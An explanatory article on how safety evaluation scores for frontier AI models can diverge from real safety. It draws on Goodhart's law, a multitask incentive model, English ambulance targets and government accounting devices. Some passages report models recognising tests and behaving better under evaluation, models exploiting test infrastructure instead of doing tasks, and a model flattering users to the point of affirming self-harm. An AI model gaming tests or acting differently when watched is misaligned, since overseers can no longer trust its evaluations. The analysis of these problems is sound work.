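# Gaming of safety evaluation scores for frontier AI models and how to detect it

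## What a safety score measures and what it leaves out

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Before releasing one, a developer normally runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model could cause serious harm and how readily it does so. The result is a safety score, which may be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, the share of attacks that get past its protections, or a result compared with a danger limit. Companies and governments rely on these scores to decide whether a model can be released and with what protections. A developer therefore has reason to want a good score as well as a safe model, and a model can score well without being safe.

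### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful when a tester tries hard to make it, such as find and exploit a software flaw or guide a novice through making a pathogen. A behaviour evaluation measures what the model tends to do in ordinary or tempting situations, including whether it refuses, flatters or deceives. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model hold up under attack. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a safeguard evaluation from 2026 in which Anthropic compared its own automated attack system with the outside hackers it had paid to break its biological-weapons filters.

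A low capability score is reassuring but a low refusal rate is not, so "better" below always means "suggesting less risk".

A safety score also depends on what the tester tested. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish the AI model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from the AI system, which adds filters, tools and an interface. An AI agent also plans and carries out multi-step tasks, such as creating files or acting on the web, with little human oversight. They warn that when a model has tools, memory and long tasks, evaluation results may depend substantially on how the tester configured the system. For example, a refusal rate measured in a plain chat window may not hold when the same model has access to someone's email account.

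### How scores enter release decisions

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a document in which the company commits to test for certain dangers and to act on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research group that evaluates frontier models, covers the twelve frameworks public in December 2025. The usual mechanism runs as follows. The company describes a level of ability that would be dangerous, most often in biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, and calls it a capability threshold. It tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must guard the model's files against theft and add protections against misuse, and if it can't do so adequately, it must hold the model back. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain such thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment,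 and eight contain conditions for halting development itself. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to risk tiers that are measurable. (The frameworks themselves keep changing: Anthropic has since replaced the version METR quotes, as Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).)

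In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without a human directing each step. This finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and then to public release, and the company was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

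Safety scores are only one input to release decisions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says "partially rely" on evaluations. But a developer whose model scores just above a threshold has to build safeguards or wait, when a slightly lower score would have let the developer release it as planned.

### Exposure: the quantity that matters

What a regulator or a member of the public would like to know is the expected harm from the model over all the settings in which people use it, whether or not anyone tested them. Call this exposure. A deployment setting is a set of conditions of use: chat or agent, with or without tools, in English or in Thai, public or inside the company. For each setting $i$, take the amount of use $n_i$, the rate of failure $f_i$ and the average severity of a failure $s_i$, multiply them, and add up the results:

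$$\text{exposure} = \sum_i n_i \times f_i \times s_i$$

A safety score is usually an estimate of $f$ for one or a few settings. It leaves out the amount of use, the severity, and any setting outside the test. Coverage is the share of the relevant settings and capability areas that the evaluation tests.

An invented example shows how much a safety score and actual safety can differ. A model handles a million interactions in each of two periods a year apart. The developer tests the model in chat but not as an agent. For simplicity, all failures are equally severe.

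| | Chat (tested) | Agent (untested) | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 800,000 × 2% = 16,000 | 200,000 × 3% = 6,000 | 22,000 |
| A year later | 400,000 × 0.5% = 2,000 | 600,000 × 4% = 24,000 | 26,000 |

The safety score, which is the chat failure rate, has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value, but the number of failures has risen 18%. Meanwhile, the share of the model's interactions that the score covers has dropped from 80% to 40%.

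At the old failure rates, the new pattern of use would also have produced 26,000 failures (8,000 in chat and 18,000 from agents). The improvement in chat prevented 6,000 failures and the deterioration in agents added 6,000, so a year of changes to the model had no net effect on the number of failures. Treating all failures as equally severe is also generous, since an agent can delete files or send money, while a chatbot can only write about it. If each agent failure does five times the damage of a chat failure, exposure rises from 46,000 units to 122,000.

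A dangerous-capability result could remove a whole class of terms from the sum at once. If a model truly can't help with a cyberattack, its failure rate for that harm is zero in every setting, however much people use it. This explains much of the appeal of capability thresholds. But a failed test is weak evidence of inability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but never upper bounds. Their best example is a test of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a common type of memory bug. The model exploited 5% of the bugs on the original benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

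### How much of the sum published benchmarks estimate

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest count of what public safety tests leave out. It reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models. The researchers searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences and a preprint library for papers that mention a benchmark together with words such as safety, fairness, privacy or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They read and coded the benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, they stopped finding new patterns, but they continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each coding.

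They found three limitations, each corresponding to a gap in the exposure sum. The first is narrow coverage. Of the benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks that their builders defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 look for new forms of a familiar risk, and just two look for dangers nobody had foreseen. In addition, 68% of the benchmarks use isolated, single-turn exchanges, which is not how agents like the one in the example above work.

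Safety scores mostly leave out the severity of harm. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only measure is a pass-or-fail rate, so a rude remark and a usable weapon recipe can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their choice of levels.

The remaining limitation is that benchmarks measure stand-ins for harm, often two steps removed from it. A benchmark's builder turns "safety" into a set of prompts, then turns the model's answers into a refusal rate or a toxicity score. Halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to actual harm.

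Yu and colleagues also accounted for one of the missing terms, how often each kind of content comes up. In a published benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 95% of hateful or toxic requests and 81% of requests for sexual content, so it failed about four times as often on sexual content. When they multiplied each failure rate by how often such content appears in WildChat, a collection of roughly a million real chatbot queries, the gap grew to a factor of about 170. In a separate trial on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard answers at a rate of 12.5% in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These numbers are rough, because WildChat's users are not a representative sample and the teenage estimates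 rest on assumed frequencies of use. Still, it seems safe to conclude that models with equal scores can differ greatly in how often people are exposed to their failures.

The 79% figure also calls for some caution. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative. They stopped when no new patterns appeared, which is a good way to find the kinds of flaw that exist but a weaker way to measure how common each one is. Their sample also included many fairness and privacy benchmarks that have little to do with whether to hold back a frontier model. Most company frameworks don't put much weight on quantitative benchmarks (METR names xAI and Magic as the exceptions). So the figure describes public research tests better than it describes the tests that decide a release.

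### When a better score counts as gaming

Gaming is any response to a score's use in decisions that improves the score without a matching fall in exposure, whether or not anyone intended it. Because the score's use must cause this divergence, gaming is linked to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it to make decisions.

The figures in the worked example show the divergence but not its cause. Suppose the developer knew the chat score would decide the next release, so it moved engineers from agent safety to chat safety, and the agent failure rate rose to 4% as a result. The move improved the score by cutting the chat failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, but it left total failures at 26,000, the same as without the move. That is gaming, even if every engineer sincerely thought the chat work was worth doing. Suppose instead that the agent team kept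 its engineers and agents failed more often because customers gave them harder tasks. The chat work then prevented 6,000 failures over 400,000 chat interactions. This isn't gaming, although the score is still a poor guide to total exposure.

Three other things can look like gaming from outside.

Because of sampling error, a model with a true failure rate of 2% will usually score between 1.1% and 2.9% on a test of 1,000 prompts. Rerunning a test can be a borderline case of gaming. A team that gets a bad result may suspect a bug in the test code, run the test again and report the better second score. The bug may be real, but if the team reruns tests only after bad results, probably because of pressure to score well, the failure rates it reports will tend to be too low. In an extreme case, reporting the lowest of eight runs would give about 1.4% on average for the same model.

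Safety tests can miss harmful behavior without anyone gaming them, because no test covers everything. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how far GPT-4o would go in flattering users, to the point of affirming self-harm. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites this as a case of tests underestimating the worst a model can do. Such a gap counts as gaming only if the use of the score helped create it or keep it open. This is hard to judge when a developer spends another year using a test suite that dates from when nearly all use was chat. The developer keeps the suite so that results stay comparable, which is a respectable reason, but it is also the suite on which the model looks best.

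Fraud requires a false statement or deliberate concealment, but every sentence in a gamed safety report can be true. Suppose a developer tests its model behind an extra filter and reports that "the model" refused 98% of harmful requests, but business customers receive the model without the filter. The 98% figure is accurate for the filtered system. Whether the report is fraudulent depends on what its writers knew and what they led readers to believe, and an outsider would struggle to establish either. This is one reason evaluation reports should record the exact system version and test setup, as the Singapore contributors recommend.

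### Who can cause it

The developer is the obvious candidate for gaming a safety score, since it trains the model and often picks the tests and writes up the results. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) advised keeping test materials secure to make it harder for developers to game the tests.

The evaluator can raise a safety score without changing the model, by setting easier tasks, grading leniently or giving up early. Evaluators may be the developer's own staff, an outside firm or a government body, and an outside tester who needs the developer's permission to test again has some reason to be lenient. Secrecy can make this hard to check. Under the voluntary American scheme of 2026, companies give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the criteria were still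 confidential in September, and neither side had to publish results or even disclose that a review took place. Secret criteria are harder for a developer to train towards, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how demanding the test was.

Gaming can also come from the model itself. Some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave better in tests. This counts as gaming even if the model is not scheming. Developers train and select models partly on test results, and good behaviour that appears only in tests earns the same score as good behaviour that holds everywhere.

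## Goodhart's law: why effort moves to what is scored

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found that incomes and interest rates predicted fairly well how much money people and firms in Britain wanted to hold. This implied that the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, and in 1971 it dropped its limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank watched most closely, though it held for a narrower measure. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the policy change. Banks, now free to compete, offered far better rates on deposits, and some customers may have profited by borrowing money just to deposit it again.

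In 1975 Goodhart drew a general lesson, partly as a joke. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes him as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Steele stresses that the law concerns real regularities, not flukes in the data. These regularities depend on the institutions of their time, so they can fail when a new policy changes those institutions.

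Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a related conclusion about social statistics in the same decade. He argued that the more a government relies on an indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

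Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern made different claims. Goodhart's is about a statistical relation, which can fail without anyone cheating. Campbell added that people have a motive to corrupt the number and that the work itself can suffer. Strathern's version leaves out Goodhart's "tend to" and, read literally, is too strong, because some targets produce real improvements. Applied to a refusal rate, Goodhart's claim implies that the rate becomes a poorer guide to exposure, and Campbell's implies that safety work may also get worse.

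### Four ways a score can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers interested in AI safety, distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score tracks its goal imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A developer that releases whichever candidate model has the best chat score will usually get a model that is safer than average, but by less than its score suggests. As a rule of thumb, if half the variation in scores has nothing to do with exposure, a model that scores 10 points above average is only 5 points better than average. Readers can discount good scores by the right amount only if they know how noisy the scores are. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which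 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. Among ordinary models, a higher refusal rate may well mean that the model is better at recognising dangerous requests. But a developer that trains hard to get the last few refusals might end up with a model that refuses anything containing the word "virus" and still helps an attacker who avoids the word. This is harder to anticipate than the regressional form because ordinary models show no sign of it.

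In causal Goodhart, the score is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the score may not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but learning to write longer answers doesn't by itself make a model's answers better. A safety test could have the same flaw if its graders gave credit for warnings. A developer could train its model to add a warning to every answer and leave the dangerous part unchanged.

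Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that manipulates the measure. A developer might train on leaked test questions, or a model might behave well because it recognises the test. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments, because their models weren't powerful enough. It has since become a practical concern. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report of frontier models that exploited the test's infrastructure or its visible test cases instead of doing the task.

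The same gap between score and behaviour could come from any of the four forms of Goodhart's law. Ulurmak and Kurban, who narrowed 2,734 records down to 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, therefore call the forms "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". Identifying the form responsible takes evidence of the mechanism. For the regressional form, that could be a fresh test on which the chosen model's advantage shrinks. For the causal form, a researcher could add the warnings alone and check whether harm changes. The review doesn't estimate how common each form is, because the studies' methods were too different to combine their results.

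### The multitask model

The four forms describe how a score diverges from its goal, but they don't predict which kinds of work will suffer. The most useful theory for predicting this is an economic model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of the paper's motivating examples was the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills on the test.

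In the model, an agent (a teacher, or here a developer) puts effort $t_1$ into a measured task and $t_2$ into an unmeasured one. Effort has a cost $C(t_1, t_2)$, and each unit of measured effort earns a reward $\alpha$. The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of one more unit of each kind of effort. The agent does some unmeasured work even without a reward, because most people like doing their job properly up to a point.

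Now increase the reward. Measured effort rises, and the effect on unmeasured effort depends on $C_{12}$, the amount by which an extra unit of measured work raises the cost of the next unit of unmeasured work. To keep $C_2$ at zero, the agent must adjust:

$$\frac{\text{change in } t_2}{\text{change in } t_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$C_{22}$ is always positive and is the rate at which unmeasured work gets harder as the agent does more of it. Unmeasured effort falls when $C_{12}$ is positive, as when the two tasks compete for the same engineers, and rises when $C_{12}$ is negative, as when work on one task makes the other easier.

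As a numerical example, suppose a team spends $t_1$ weeks on chat safety, which a test scores, and $t_2$ weeks on agent safety, which no test scores. The cost function is $C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + c\,t_1 t_2 - b(t_1 + t_2)$, where $c$ is the interaction $C_{12}$ and $b$ reflects how much the team likes the work. With $b$ set to 6, 4 and 2 in the three cases, the team starts with four weeks of each. The reward then rises from 0 to 3.

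| How the tasks interact | $C_{12}$ | Weeks on chat safety | Weeks on agent safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2 |
| They are independent | 0 | 4 → 7 | 4 → 4 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 6 |

Even when the tasks compete, the stronger reward isn't necessarily bad. Chat safety gains four weeks and agent safety loses two, so the team prevents less harm overall only if a week of agent work prevents more than twice as much harm as a week of chat work. The same trade-off appears in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward:

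$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of one more unit of each kind of work. The denominator makes the reward smaller when the measure is noisy ($\sigma^2$) and the agent dislikes risk ($r$). When $B_2$ is large enough, the numerator is negative and the best policy would penalise good scores. With the competing tasks in the table, this happens once $B_2$ is more than twice $B_1$.

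In the extreme case, the agent cares only about total hours, and any reward for the measured task, however small, draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a home-renovation contractor. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. On a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the owner's wishes.

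An AI developer's position is slightly different. A fixed, published test can't reward work outside it, as a formal proof has since confirmed, but the developer can still lose customers or face lawsuits over harm in untested settings. In the example above, that risk would increase agent work at every level of the chat reward, but agent work would still fall as the chat reward grew.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could set up separate teams for chat and agent safety. This would help within each team, but whoever divides the budget between them would still be tempted to favor the team whose work is easier to measure.

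### English ambulances and the eight-minute target

The best-documented test of these ideas comes from the English health service. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied its "star ratings", annual grades of zero to three stars that the government published for each health organisation. The grade combined about 50 kinds of targets, and a few key targets counted most. Managers could lose their jobs over a bad grade. For ambulance services, a key target was to reach 75% of category A calls (possibly life-threatening emergencies) within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but ambulance services received star ratings only from 2002.

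Reported performance then improved sharply. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that three services met the target in 2000–2001, and 26 of 31 did in 2004–2005. Wales had the same target without star ratings and never met it. Its government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Welsh service also had old ambulances and inflexible shifts, but it suggests that the ratings had an effect.

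Some of the improvement was only in the records. The number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but inspectors found services with a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few calls just after. They fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the record. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval. They concluded that staff in around a third of services had "corrected" times by hand. A spike alone doesn't prove gaming, though. One service had spikes at every whole minute because staff had rounded many of the times they entered.

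The inspectors estimated that "corrections" to recorded times improved reported performance by at most 6%, compared with gains of up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings produced substantial improvements. That seems right, but the 6% covers only altered times. Services also had discretion over which calls counted as category A, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to fit the target, although inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, which improves the score without falsifying any records but makes rural patients wait longer.

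Less urgent calls provide a test of the multitask model. No target rewarded services for reaching these calls within eight minutes, and in each year from 2000–2001 to 2004–2005 only one service reached 75% of them in that time. A less important target covered reaching them within 14 or 19 minutes, and performance got worse when the government dropped it for half a year. This fits the prediction that effort follows the reward. It is weaker evidence that the key target took resources away from less urgent calls, because the number of services reaching 75% of them within eight minutes stayed the same rather than falling. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a similar problem under later rules, when no target covered patients who weren't in immediate need and they sometimes waited several hours.

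Bevan and Hood found a clearer case of harm at a major hospital, where the eye clinic met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result.

Bevan and Hood couldn't establish how much of the overall improvement was genuine. The organisations under assessment supplied much of the data, nobody audited it systematically, and evidence of gaming emerged haphazardly from separate inquiries. The official figures sometimes differed from other sources. In 2004–2005, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said the same. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of organisations, but those studies covered different targets and used different methods, so their figures can't be combined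 into an estimate for the whole service.

### When pushing harder makes things worse

The multitask model is about where effort goes. A separate line of mathematical work asks how hard one can push on an imperfect score before the results get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score $M$ as the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

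$$M = G + \xi$$

The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones almost never happen and the law is very weak, so a higher score still indicates a better outcome, just not by as much. If errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large ones are rare but do happen, and among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse outcome.

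Suppose a model's score is its true safety plus an independent error, and true safety is normally distributed among candidate models with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, models that score 3 and 10 have expected true safety of 1.5 and 5. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with two degrees of freedom), the expected values are about 0.9 and 0.3. A score of 10 is then almost certainly due to a very large error, so it is weak evidence of the model's safety, and the developer would do better to choose the model that scored 3.

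In this example, expected safety never falls below the average of 0, so extreme optimisation does no better than picking a model at random, and worse than stopping earlier. For the outcome to become worse than average, the error has to depend on the goal. There is reason to think it does for safety scores. A refusal rate can't go above 100%, but the harm from a model has no such limit, so the largest errors will be models that score well and turn out to be extremely harmful, which breaks the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation that doesn't need this assumption, but applying any of these results to a real safety score would still require data on rare and severe failures, which pass-or-fail tests don't provide.

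*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from this mathematics that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation turns harmful, that the conditions for a good outcome are narrow and unlikely to hold, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. The first claim is plausible, but the second is more doubtful, because not knowing the error's distribution isn't evidence that it has a heavy tail. The argument may justify caution, but it can't show whether a particular safety score has already become misleading.

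### Is the law too general to predict anything?

Goodhart's law is hard to disprove because it doesn't predict when a measure will fail. If a score stops tracking harm, that looks like confirmation, but a believer can explain a score that keeps working by saying the pressure was too weak or too brief. The four forms of the law don't help much, since together they cover nearly every way a measure can fail. Goodhart did observe that across developed countries in the early 1970s, the relation that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure of money. That comparison could have contradicted the law, but it gives little guidance on which safety scores will fail.

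The multitask model is easier to prove wrong. It predicts that a stronger reward for one task will reduce work on unscored tasks that compete with it for effort, and improve results on unscored tasks that benefit from the same work. The model would be wrong if a stronger reward for chat safety led a developer to do more agent safety work even though the two competed for the same engineers. Some evidence also supports its predictions about contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms that chose between their own sales staff and independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty in measuring individual sales, which fits the idea that firms avoid strong incentives when they can't measure performance well.

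This reply works only if the analyst decides beforehand which tasks compete. If the analyst infers that chat and agent safety compete only after seeing agent failures rise, the model can be made to fit any result, just as the law can. The analyst can check in advance, for example, whether one team works on both chat and agent safety, or whether one filter protects both. These two situations lead to opposite predictions about how a tougher chat test will affect agent safety.

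The basic version of the model also leaves out dishonest reporting. An ambulance controller who records a nine-minute response as eight minutes hasn't moved effort from one kind of patient to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general framework does allow for activities that improve the measure but bring no benefit, and their example is manipulating accounting figures.

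## How governments reduce a reported deficit without improving their finances

Governments manipulate accounting figures too, and economists have worked out in some detail how they do it and how an outsider might notice.

A government's deficit is the amount by which its spending exceeds its revenue in a year. Its debt is what it owes on a particular date. Governments normally borrow to cover a deficit, so each year's deficit adds to the debt.

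Accountants have two main ways to measure a deficit. Cash accounting records a transaction when money changes hands, while accrual accounting records it when the government earns the money or becomes liable for it. If a teacher's work this year earns her a pension that starts in 2050, accrual accounts show the cost this year, but cash accounts show nothing until 2050. If the government buys an office building, the cash deficit rises at once by the full price, but accrual accounts treat the building as an asset and spread its cost over time as it wears out. Many governments use a mixture of the two.

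The choice matters more once there is a limit on the deficit. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, countries that wanted to adopt the euro had to bring their deficits down to 3% of GDP, and the Stability and Growth Pact later kept the limit in force. The EU judged the first applicants for the euro on their 1997 figures. *Public Sector Creative Accounting* (Hodges, 2017) cites a count of 14 member states, of which eleven exceeded the limit in 1995 or 1996 but only three did in 1997 or 1998.

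Suppose a government has a deficit of 3.4% of GDP and a target of 3%. It could cut spending by 0.4% of GDP, which will upset voters this year, or arrange a transaction that brings in 0.4% now and costs slightly more later, which will upset almost nobody. A different government may be in office when the money is due. Hodges adds that few people have much reason to read government accounts closely, so the risk of getting caught is low, while missing the target can have serious consequences. Under these conditions, we would expect the deficit to become a poorer guide to public finances, in line with Goodhart's law.

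### What an accounting device is

An accounting device is a transaction that lowers the reported deficit without improving the government's finances. Timothy Irwin, an economist who studied such devices at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), treats them in *Some Algebra of Fiscal Transparency* (2012) as transactions in unrecognised assets and liabilities, meaning those that accountants leave off the balance sheet.

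In simple form, let $A$ and $L$ be the assets and liabilities on the balance sheet, and $A^*$ and $L^*$ the ones left off it. The government's true net worth is $A + A^* - L - L^*$, and its true deficit is the amount by which this falls over the year. The reported deficit is the fall in $A - L$ alone. Ignoring changes in market prices, it follows that

$$\text{reported deficit} = \text{true deficit} + \Delta A^* - \Delta L^*$$

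where $\Delta$ means the change over the year. A government can therefore reduce its reported deficit in two ways without reducing the true one. It can sell an asset that isn't on the balance sheet, which makes $\Delta A^*$ negative, or it can take on an obligation that won't appear there, which makes $\Delta L^*$ positive.

A pension takeover works in the second way. A company has promised its workers pensions worth 11 in today's money and has set aside assets of 10 to pay for them. The government takes over the whole scheme but records only the assets in its accounts, not the promise.

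| | Reported accounts | Full accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Assets received | +10 | +10 |
| Pension obligations taken on | not recognised | −11 |
| Effect on net worth | +10 | −1 |
| Effect on this year's deficit | 10 lower | 1 higher |

In the equation, the true deficit rises by 1 and $\Delta L^*$ is 11, so the reported deficit changes by 1 − 11 = −10. Paying the pensions raises the government's reported deficits in later years. The reported deficit would still initially fall by 10 if the pensions were worth exactly 10 and the takeover left the government no better or worse off.

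France did this with France Telecom in 1997 and with two energy companies, EDF and GDF, in 2005. Paul and Schalck point out that the public deficit was in danger of exceeding its limit in both years, and they don't think the timing was a coincidence. Portugal made a similar deal with Portugal Telecom, in which the treasury took on €2.8 billion of pension liabilities, IPE reported. European accounting rules at the time permitted this, but the IMF's statistical standard required governments to record the pension liability in the same year as the cash, which would have cancelled the gain.

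### The main types

Irwin (2012), in *Accounting Devices and Fiscal Illusions*, surveyed devices that governments had used and sorted them by what improves now and what gets worse later.

| | Later: more spending | Later: less revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **Now: more revenue** | Hidden borrowing (pension takeovers) | Disinvestment (selling an asset that earns fees) |
| **Now: less spending** | Deferred spending (paying a bill next year) | Foregone investment (letting a company build a road and keep the tolls) |

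A refundable tax is another kind of hidden borrowing, because taxpayers are in effect lending the government money. Disinvestment includes selling the right to future income. Greece, for example, gave up years of airport fees and lottery proceeds in return for cash from banks, according to the Mercatus Center, which draws on reporting by the New York Times. As early as the 1570s, officials of Philip II of Spain planned to collect about a million ducats from the Kingdom of Naples over two years, in place of 15 annual tax payments of 100,000 ducats.

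CRFB's *IMF Warns of Fiscal Gimmickry*, a summary by an American budget watchdog, lists a fifth type from Irwin's survey, "disappearing government", in which the government moves liabilities to a body that doesn't count as part of it. Before 2008, the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were outside the federal budget, although nearly everyone expected the government to back them. Hodges describes a smaller case from Finland. A city sold its water utility for €150 million to an energy company it also owned, and lent the company the money to pay for it. The sale helped balance the city's budget, even though the city still controlled the utility.

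Governments have good reasons for some of these transactions. A private owner may run a port better than a ministry does, in which case selling it could leave taxpayers better off. The same contract can therefore be sensible policy in one country and an accounting device in another, and it lowers the reported deficit equally in both.

### Three more devices

In a public-private partnership, a company builds and maintains a road or hospital, for example, and the government pays for it over 20 or 30 years. In the IMF's *Disappearing Deficits* (2012), Irwin compares this to buying on an instalment plan, except that government accounts have seldom shown the instalments as a liability.

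Suppose a road costs 100 to build. If the government borrows the 100 at 4% over 25 years, it pays 6.4 a year. If a company finances the road instead and needs a 6% return, it would charge the government 7.8 a year. The partnership keeps the whole 100 out of the deficit in the year of construction, but the government has promised payments worth 122 in today's money at its own borrowing rate. The partnership makes sense if the company can save more than 22 by building or running the road better. It might, but a government close to its deficit limit has reason to sign even if the company can't. Easterly, Irwin and Servén say in *Walking up the Down Escalator* that cash targets in general encourage governments to seek private finance whatever its real benefits.

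In a sale and leaseback, the government sells a building it occupies and rents it back from the buyer. Arizona did this with many state buildings in 2010 to help cover its deficit. Cash accounts never listed the building as an asset, so the whole sale price looks like income. But the government has really borrowed against the building, and the rent is the repayment.

The Greek currency swaps of 2001 to 2007 hid debt. A currency swap is a contract to exchange payments in one currency for payments in another, and at market rates it has no value to either side on the day they sign it. Greece owed money in dollars and yen, and it arranged swaps at exchange rates more favourable than the market's. Suppose it owed 90 dollars when a euro cost 0.90 dollars, so that the debt was worth 100 euros. A swap at one dollar per euro would reduce the recorded debt to 90 euros. Greece would in effect have borrowed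 the other 10 euros, which it would have to repay with interest through later payments under the contract. The official debt figure left out such payments because they were owed under a swap rather than a loan.

### Comparing the debt with the deficits

If a government reports small deficits year after year while its debt grows quickly, something is missing from the deficits. Economists call the difference the stock-flow adjustment:

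$$\text{change in debt} = \text{deficit} + \text{stock-flow adjustment}$$

The adjustment is useful because a government under pressure to report a low deficit may still have to borrow the money it needs. But it detects only some ways of lowering the reported deficit, and it also changes because of events unrelated to deception. Each invented example below starts with a government that spends 30 more than it collects.

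| What happens | Reported deficit | Rise in debt | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Takes over a pension scheme, uses its 10 in cash to borrow less | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Takes over the scheme and keeps its 10 in shares | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Records a subsidy of 10 to the state railway as a purchase of shares | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Its currency falls, adding 10 to its foreign debt | 30 | 40 | +10 |
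| Borrows an extra 10 for a national savings fund | 30 | 40 | +10 |

The pension takeover goes completely undetected if the government receives cash and uses it to borrow less. The falling currency and the savings fund are legitimate but look the same as the disguised subsidy. A Greek-style swap would lower the recorded debt without changing the deficit, and the resulting negative adjustment could hide a positive one elsewhere.

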